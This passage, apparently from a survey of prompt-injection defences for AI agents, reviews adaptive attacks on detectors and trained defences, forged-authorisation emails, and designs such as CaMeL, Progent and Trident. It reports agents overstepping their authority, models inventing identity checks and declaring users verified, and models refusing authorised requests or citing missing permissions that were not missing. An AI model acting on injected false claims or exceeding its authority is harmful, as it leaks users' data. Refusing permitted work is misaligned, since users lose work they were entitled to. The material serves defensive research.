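Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign, a Llama model with SecAlign-style training, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the rate was 96% when automated search was used to find attacks. StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.

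Four of the defences are detectors that label text as safe or unsafe. The search got past three of them over 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request to see whether it makes the same tool calls. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

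These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one the way its original paper did. However, they also ran eight set-ups on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker reached their goal, and the utility with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Utility (Gemini) |
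|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwich | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

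With Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the defences hardly slowed the attacker. The median successful search took 13 tries against the undefended model and 14 with spotlighting. PIGuard raised this to 46 tries and stopped more attacks than any other defence, but it also blocked almost half of the legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's modest protection would survive if it were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

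The results for GPT-5 Mini are less bleak than the paper's main finding. Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks by 19 to 28 percentage points. With 80 scenarios, a reduction that large is probably not due to chance, although the search's results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would beat this model too, but did not test that.

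People also find attacks that automated search misses. Of the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the search, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. The best contestant to try all 29 succeeded in 75%. The organisers, who offered a first prize of $8,000, did not tell contestants that a defence might be in use, so the contestants knew less than attackers are assumed to know in a standard threat model.

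Most individual submissions still failed. On GPT-5, fewer than 3% worked, with or without a defence. That figure alone would make the model look safer than it is, because someone eventually succeeded in each of the shared scenarios.

Adaptive attacks have also succeeded against models trained to resist prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues cite Jia and others, who raised the success score of attacks on SecAlign to 0.88 out of 1 on one benchmark and 0.46 on another. They also cite Pandya and others, who broke StruQ, SecAlign and a successor up to 85–95% of the time.

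These failures involved models trained on fixed attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, image-recognition models gained meaningful protection only when the attacks adapted during training, and even then only against attacks of the same kind. OpenAI later trained GPT-5-Mini-R in roughly this way, which cut the success of adaptive human attackers to about a third of its previous level.

### Rules enforced outside the model

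Nasr and colleagues did not attack designs that enforce rules outside the model. In CaMeL and similar designs, a planner chooses the tool calls before any model reads untrusted content. They left these designs out because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the agent's next step depends partly on what it reads.

Instead of getting past a classifier, an adaptive attacker facing these designs has to reach the goal through actions that the policy allows, or find a part of the system that still relies on a model's judgement. Progent checks every tool call against a policy, but it still relies on a model's judgement because a language model writes the policy and proposes changes to it.

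In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack aimed at that model. They ran AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired each of the first eight user tasks in three workplaces with every injection task in the same workplace, and repeated the whole test three times. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Workplace | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
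|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the standard attack's success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average. This agrees with the developers' own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, in which attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. The results are encouraging but far from conclusive.

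One problem is that the agent was too weak to carry out many of the attacker's tasks. Qwen2.5-7B could complete only three of the six injection tasks in the Workspace suite even when asked directly. Injections in that suite never worked even without a defence, so that third of the test could not show whether Progent helped. A more capable agent could carry out more of an attacker's tasks. A more capable policy writer might be harder to fool, or it might be easier to persuade that an unusual request is reasonable.

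The attack was also a single hand-written template that nobody revised when it failed. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. If they had tried only one attack text, many of the defences they broke would have looked sound.

The template was a poor attack, because its 2.6% success rate was lower than the standard attack's. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so adapting should never lower the success rate. Choosing the better of the two attacks in each workplace would have given 3.7% in banking, 10.8% in Slack and a mean of 4.8% across all workplaces. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant for the policy writer made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions.

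In this test, the defence reduced average utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, but they describe their result as a preliminary data point. They name two stronger tests that remain to be done: an attack that software optimises using the model's internal numbers, and one that achieves its goal using only permitted actions.

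### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Narisetty and colleagues quote results from tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, run with the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of working, attackers would have succeeded in about 38% of cases with ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% with a hundred. The measured figures are lower, and far lower at a hundred attempts, probably because some cases are easy to attack while others resist any number of attempts.

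This could happen if, for example, attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and each attempt in the other 63% has about a 7.5% chance of success. The average chance of success on a first attempt would still be 4.7%.

| Attempts | Measured | Same risk in every case | 37% of cases never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The model's two numbers were set using the measured rates for one and a hundred attempts, so it had to match those rows. Its estimate for ten attempts is within half a percentage point of the measured rate, which was not used to set them. Other patterns could also fit. The real cases probably range from easy to very hard, and in some where a hundred attempts failed, an attack might succeed within a thousand.

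The average therefore obscures a large difference between tasks. Repeated attempts gain an attacker little on the resistant tasks, but on the others the attacker has a better than even chance of success after nine attempts. A developer who finds out which tasks are vulnerable can restrict the agent's permissions for those tasks only.

OpenAI's human test of GPT-5-Mini-R shows the same unevenness. Attackers succeeded in 0.4% of attempts and made an average of 52 attempts per task. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, they would have beaten the model on about 19% of tasks, but they beat it on nearly 12%.

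Attackers in research tests also get more feedback than many real attackers do. The attack software used by Nasr and colleagues could see how the agent responded to each attempt. A stranger who emails someone's assistant may see nothing when an attack fails, and a hundred strange emails could attract attention. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the stranger can buy a copy, practise on it in private and send only the email that worked. Practice helps less when the attacker has to guess the agent's instructions and permissions.

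### Resistance of current models

Newer models resist injection better on many tests, but the results depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

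Attack success rates on coding tasks have stayed low. The agency Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, gives rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8 under adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and each attempt is equally likely to succeed and independent of the others, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, the model is very resistant.

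Comparing scores from different system cards is risky. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a worse coding score. The model may have become easier to attack, or Anthropic may have used harder scenarios or stronger attacks. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is safer because both figures come from the same card.

Progress has also been uneven. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but it scored between two earlier models on tests of coding and computer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026),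 has a section on prompt injection in agents.

OpenAI's models resist direct injection better than indirect injection. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, which is one failure in 10,000 compared with about one in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the GPT-5.6 system card, where attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and external content. The indirect figure is more relevant to a mail assistant, because attackers reach it through the inbox rather than the chat window. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's, which come from different scenarios and allow different numbers of attempts.

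A low failure rate in a developer's own tests may not carry over to other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour by the model itself. It says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider evidence that the model can recognise when it is being tested. The same caution is reasonable for injection tests, especially old public ones that a model may have seen in training.

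*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and attacks modelled on real ones. PromptArmor says that no other benchmark it knows of has produced a successful attack on this model. If so, a score of zero for Gemini 4 Carbon on another benchmark means that the test did not include an attack that works, much as it did for GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo's standard attack.

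## Can an agent tell a false authorisation from a true one?

The mail assistant could resist every injected command and still send the stranger the draft budget, because the stranger only claims that the assistant already has permission to send it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that injection increasingly relies on false claims like this one, and that defences built to separate instructions from data miss them. The agent has to judge whether an action is appropriate in its context, and the attacker supplies part of that context. Because the same words can be harmless or an attack, *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) treats the authority of the source as a separate question from the content of the request.

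### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their account of context from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that protecting privacy means keeping the flow of information appropriate to its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

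The theory describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the sender may share it). In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), Nissenbaum illustrates them with a mortgage application. The table shows that example and the budget email.

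| Parameter | Mortgage application | The budget, as the stranger presents it | The budget, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The applicant | The company | The company |
| Sender | A credit bureau | The user, through the assistant | The user, through the assistant |
| Recipient | The bank | Someone the user has agreed to share it with | A stranger |
| Information type | A credit report | A draft budget | A draft budget |
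| Transmission principle | The applicant has signed a waiver | The user has given permission | The user has not given permission |

Nissenbaum stresses that the parameters are independent, so a rule about one can't replace rules about the others. For example, a rule against sending sensitive information would keep it from the stranger but also from the credit bureau.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply this framework to an agent's actions. The agent has to identify the parameters, decide whether the applicable norm permits the action, and keep requests separate when they arrive together. An attacker can interfere with these three steps by, respectively, misrepresenting the facts, arguing about what is appropriate, and mixing a forbidden request with a permitted one.

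### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing defences on pairs of business emails written by a language model. In one email of each pair, the sender falsely claims or implies that someone has already approved a reply by the assistant. The other email has a neutral remark of similar length in place of the claim. Both mention an assistant or an automated reply, so those words don't reveal which email is the attack.

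The user's request differs too. With the false claim, the user has asked only for something like a summary, and the assistant should send nothing. With the neutral remark, the user has asked the assistant to deal with such messages, and it should reply.

Injection detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails, where 0.5 is chance. A detector trained to recognise claims of prior approval would probably do well on these pairs, but it would also flag an honest auditor who mentions a real agreement.

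An agent has an advantage over a detector here because it also sees the user's request. It could handle all the false claims correctly by never sending mail when the user had asked it only to read. SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions injected into data, still sent mail in 85% to 88% of these cases, compared with 50% to 54% for its base model. The training may not have helped because the emails contained no explicit command for it to suppress, but that doesn't explain why the model did worse than its base.

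Other models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, sent mail in response to 0.67% of the false claims.

### When the attacker can revise the story

That rate rose to 96.7% when an attacker could revise the emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the attacker and the mail assistant in 150 scenarios. After each failed email, a judge model reported how the assistant had interpreted the claim, and the attacker tried again. The attacker could send three separate series of up to 15 emails per scenario, and the attack counted as successful if any email made the assistant send a message.

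Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The original emails were weak examples of the technique. In response to one of them, the assistant pointed out that the claim of permission came from the sender, not the user. In the most common kind of successful attack, the assistant mistook a forged message for the user's own words.

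The best emails also worked unchanged on other models. They deceived Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. All of these models now have successors, which may be harder to deceive.

The set-up favoured the attacker by revealing the assistant's system prompt and by instructing the assistant to send mail without asking the user whenever sending seemed appropriate. The 96.7% therefore applies to an assistant with no confirmation step. It also measures only the model's judgement, with no policy check on its actions. In every scenario the user had asked the assistant only to read, so a check that allowed sending only at the user's request would have blocked all the attacks.

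In another version, the attacking model was instructed to argue, without misstating the facts, that replying was right, for instance because silence would harm the user. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't consider the 79.0% figure firm, because the attacking model sometimes broke its instructions and invented the user's consent.

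### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets an assistant handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asks for something outside that permission. In one, the user lets a colleague have standard financial reports, and the colleague later asks the assistant to approve an expense.

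In some runs, the assistant first saw one to ten ordinary requests from the same colleague. The table shows how often it carried out the request that went too far.

| Model | No record of past requests | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The record seems to have helped the models work out what the permission covered. It didn't just make them more reluctant to act, since they still carried out over 90% of the permitted requests. An attacker could exploit the models' use of the record by first sending harmless requests to make a later harmful one look normal.

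Some of the answers marked correct are debatable. In another conversation, the user tells the assistant that it can make or update tasks when a colleague asks. The colleague then asks it to mark a task as high priority. The researchers count this as exceeding what the user authorised, though many people would call it an update. They acknowledge that their tests assume a single right answer where reasonable people may disagree.

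In each of the last experiment's 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards an outsider's email and asks for both an internal task that the user has authorised and a message to the outsider that the user has not approved. The assistants nearly always did the internal task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2.

When the user had added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The agents relied mostly on the user's instruction to tell the requests apart. But users often delegate casually and don't think of such limits in advance. A limit that is too broad also blocks messages they would have wanted.

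### The trade-off theorem

In all these experiments, the researchers assumed the agent had enough information to act correctly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a theorem about cases where it doesn't.

Suppose the user has told the mail assistant to send people any document the user has agreed to share with them. The user makes these agreements by phone, and the assistant has no record of them. One morning, the auditor emails to ask for the draft budget and correctly says the user agreed to share it. On another morning, the user has made no such agreement, but the stranger sends an identical email in the auditor's name, and the assistant can't check the address.

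Call the true case w⁺ and the false case w⁻. In either case the agent has an observation O(w), which consists of the evidence it has verified and everything else it has seen, including its memory and earlier messages. Let π(o) be the probability that the agent sends the budget after observing o. The theorem is:

If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), then π(O(w⁻)) + [1 − π(O(w⁺))] = 1.

The first term is the chance that the agent wrongly sends the budget to the stranger, and the second, in square brackets, is the chance that it wrongly refuses the auditor.

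Let o be the observation, which is the same in both cases, and let p = π(o) be the probability that the agent sends the budget. Sending is an error if the authorisation is false, and refusing is an error if it is true, so the two error probabilities are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1.

If the agent has a 30% chance of acting on such an email, it leaks the budget to the stranger 30% of the time and refuses the auditor 70% of the time. Training that lowers the leak rate to 5% raises the rate of refusing the auditor to 95%. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, and an agent that always responds the same way is wrong every time in one of the two cases.

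The theorem rules out avoiding both errors, but one may be rarer or less harmful than the other, so a developer can choose the one that does less harm on average for each kind of action. Suppose one such email in 100 is false, refusing the auditor does 1 unit of harm, and sending the budget to a stranger does 1,000. Always sending then does an average of 10 units of harm per email (0.01 × 1,000), and always refusing does 0.99 (0.99 × 1), so the assistant should refuse. If the document were a lunch menu and leaking it did only 5 units of harm, always sending would do an average of 0.05 units, and the assistant should send.

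The theorem applies however intelligent the model is, because it covers every possible way of responding to the observation. Greater intelligence can't help an agent tell a false email from a true one when there is no difference to notice. Most false emails do differ from true ones in some detail that a better model could notice, so OpenAI may well be right to expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would.

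The theorem applies only if the two observations are identical, and it does not show that such a pair of cases exists for any particular agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, but don't prove, the broader claim that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate. They reason that attackers can invent endless contexts, while any method of verification covers only some claims. Their broader claim is plausible for an assistant that handles everything in a mailbox, but much less so for an agent that only pays fixed amounts to suppliers already on file.

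### Checking the claim

Verification removes the condition by making the observations different. There are several ways to do this for the budget email.

The mail server could check who sent the message. If the assistant learns that the message came from the auditor's known domain in the true case but not in the false one, then O(w⁺) and O(w⁻) differ, and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. The assistant can then send the budget when the authorisation is true and refuse when it is false.

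The assistant could also check a record, such as a list of people allowed to see the budget, as long as outsiders can't add themselves to it. Checking the user's sent mail would probably have exposed many of the forgeries in the iterated attack too, because messages the user never wrote would be missing from it.

The software could also ask the user, as long as the question reaches them. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies browser agents that press the approval button themselves, so no person sees the request for consent.

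The result of a check has to come from outside the conversation. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that say they can't authenticate a user who claims to be their developer, then invent a test, mark the user's answers and declare the user verified. Someone who isn't the developer could pass the same test. According to the paper, developers should never grant access to tools on the basis of such a judgement.

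A valid signature also doesn't make a message true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested agents choosing between two software packages. The description of one package contained a false claim by its publisher about the other, for example that its developers had stopped work on it. The agent in the main test chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. When the description came with a valid signature, the agent still chose that package in 69 cases, and half of its replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Other models ranged from never falling for the attack to almost always doing so.

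The signature proved only who was speaking. Louck and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the speaker has standing, meaning the right to make claims about that subject. A publisher may describe its own package, for example, but may not declare a competitor's discontinued. Software can often check standing without finding out whether the claim is true, because a registry already records who owns each package. A gate based on this idea stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and changed none of 348 honest choices. When the model was only told whose words it was reading, the attack still worked in all 72 cases.

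Under this rule, a stranger could tell the mail assistant who they are and what they want, but only the user could say what the user has agreed to. The assistant would treat "the user has authorised this" in anyone else's email as the sender's claim, never as fact. This would stop the budget email without the assistant having to detect the lie. The auditor, whose claim is honest, would also have to wait until the user confirmed it.

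### What models do with verified information

Once the software has verified the facts, the model still has to use them properly. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 pairs of office scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request and the same document, but they differ in either who wrote the document or what the user has permission to do, so the assistant should act in one and refuse in the other. A model must handle both correctly to get the pair right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

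Siu and colleagues tested ten models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, in April and May 2026. They first gave the models no information about authority, so the models received the same input in both halves of the test. They then added a verified label with each document's author and a list of the user's permissions. Finally, they calculated what would happen if software also blocked every unauthorised tool call.

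| Set-up | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests not completed | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 60% | 39% | 5.8% |
| Verified author and permissions | 14% | 37% | 49.3% |
| The same, with unauthorised calls blocked | 0% | 37% | 62.9% |

The first row is close to a direct demonstration of the theorem. The observations are identical, and the two error rates add up to 99%, which differs from 100% by no more than chance variation between runs would produce. In the second row, the error rates add up to only 51% because the observations differ.

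Nearly all of that improvement came from refusing unauthorised requests. The models still failed more than a third of the authorised ones, which the theorem does not require. In 22% of a sample of 500 such failures, the model refused, saying the information was sensitive, and didn't mention authorisation. In another 12%, it claimed that some permission was missing when the software hadn't indicated this. With full information, 15% of the failures happened because the model ran out of the five turns the test allowed.

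Perfect blocking raises the score only to 62.9%, because software can block a call that the model shouldn't make but can't supply one that the model fails to make. When the answer depends on who wrote the document, even this is a hypothetical upper limit, since the software would have to know which text caused the call. When the answer depends only on the user's permissions, a simple lookup is enough.

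### Isolation or judgement

Researchers disagree about how much an agent should rely on judgement. One side prefers isolation, as in CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before any model reads untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that isolation will prevent agents from doing some tasks. In the theorem's terms, isolation sets the chance of acting on an email's claim to zero, so the stranger never gets the budget, and the auditor gets it only if the user's own request provides for it.

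This tradeoff can be worthwhile because the guarantee holds however persuasive the next email is, whereas an agent that uses its judgement has to withstand every attempt. Fewer tasks may also be lost as these designs improve. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues found that better prompts considerably improved the performance of their isolated agents. They suggest that many tasks that seem to depend on what the agent reads actually don't, because a planner can prepare for the likely situations in advance.

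Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that future agents will have to act on what they read. People want an assistant that can answer their mail as well as summarise it, and the right reply depends on what other people claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect defences that separate instructions from data to cover a shrinking share of attacks. Their experiments support the view that current models judge context badly, but that is equally a reason not to rely on the models' judgement.

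Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. They note that an ordinary error, such as a missing piece of software, can break a fixed plan. By the count they cite, only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through, so fixed plans look better on that benchmark than they would in practice. They would let models make only narrow security decisions, based on structured information rather than free text from strangers. They want the system to ask the user when the user's intention is ambiguous, because even a perfect model couldn't know which emails a particular user considers urgent.

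Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also suggest that the model reason about context while the surrounding system checks claims against the facts. So both sides accept that text from outside should not be able to grant permissions by itself, and they differ mainly on how much else it may determine.

### Combining the two

*Trident* (2026) describes a system that lets untrusted content influence an agent's plan by a limited amount. Its running example is a request to handle whatever a caterer asks for in a forwarded email, including payment. A planner that gets no information from the email can't do this task, but one that reads the email might pay an attacker.

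Trident divides the work among three models. One reads the email but has no tools. Another plans the actions without seeing the email's text, and a third writes the permissions using only trusted information, such as the user's request. Ordinary code checks everything they produce.

The planner can ask the reading model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. The code counts how much information each answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so after three of them an attacker who controls the email can steer the agent into at most 2³ = 8 courses of action. The full limit is 2^(β+σ), where β is the budget for answers and σ is a budget for other signals that an attacker could trigger, such as a failed query. Every action must also follow fixed rules set by an administrator. The developers proved the limit with the proof checker Lean,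 and it holds even if all three models misbehave.

The payment rule accepts an account number only from the company's own vendor records, so any new bank details the email gives for the caterer have no effect. No model has to decide whether those details are genuine. If a legitimate action falls outside the permissions for the task, the software shows the user the exact tool call and asks for approval.

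The developers sort requests by how much they leave to the content:

- A request may specify every action, such as sending Jane a particular message. An email has no say in what happens, and isolation loses nothing.
- The caterer request leaves the actions open but fixes whose email it is, what it concerns and which account pays. The combined design is most useful for requests of this kind.
- "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything open except where to look. The developers concede that no policy can always separate the user's intention from an attacker's here, and aim at least to prevent attacks.

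On a new benchmark of 45 such tasks, Trident completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more tasks than CaMeL, FIDES or Progent did, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the requests for approval. Trident's developers designed the benchmark, and it covers the kind of task Trident was built for.

Even in the caterer example, the system can't check one claim, the amount of the invoice. The vendor record contains the caterer's account number but not the amount owed, so the administrator can only set a cap, in this case $5,000. An outsider gains little by inflating the invoice, since the money still goes to the real caterer. But the agent can't tell a true invoice for $4,000 from a false one. The user can lower the cap by naming a maximum in the request, or phone the caterer and ask what the bill was.
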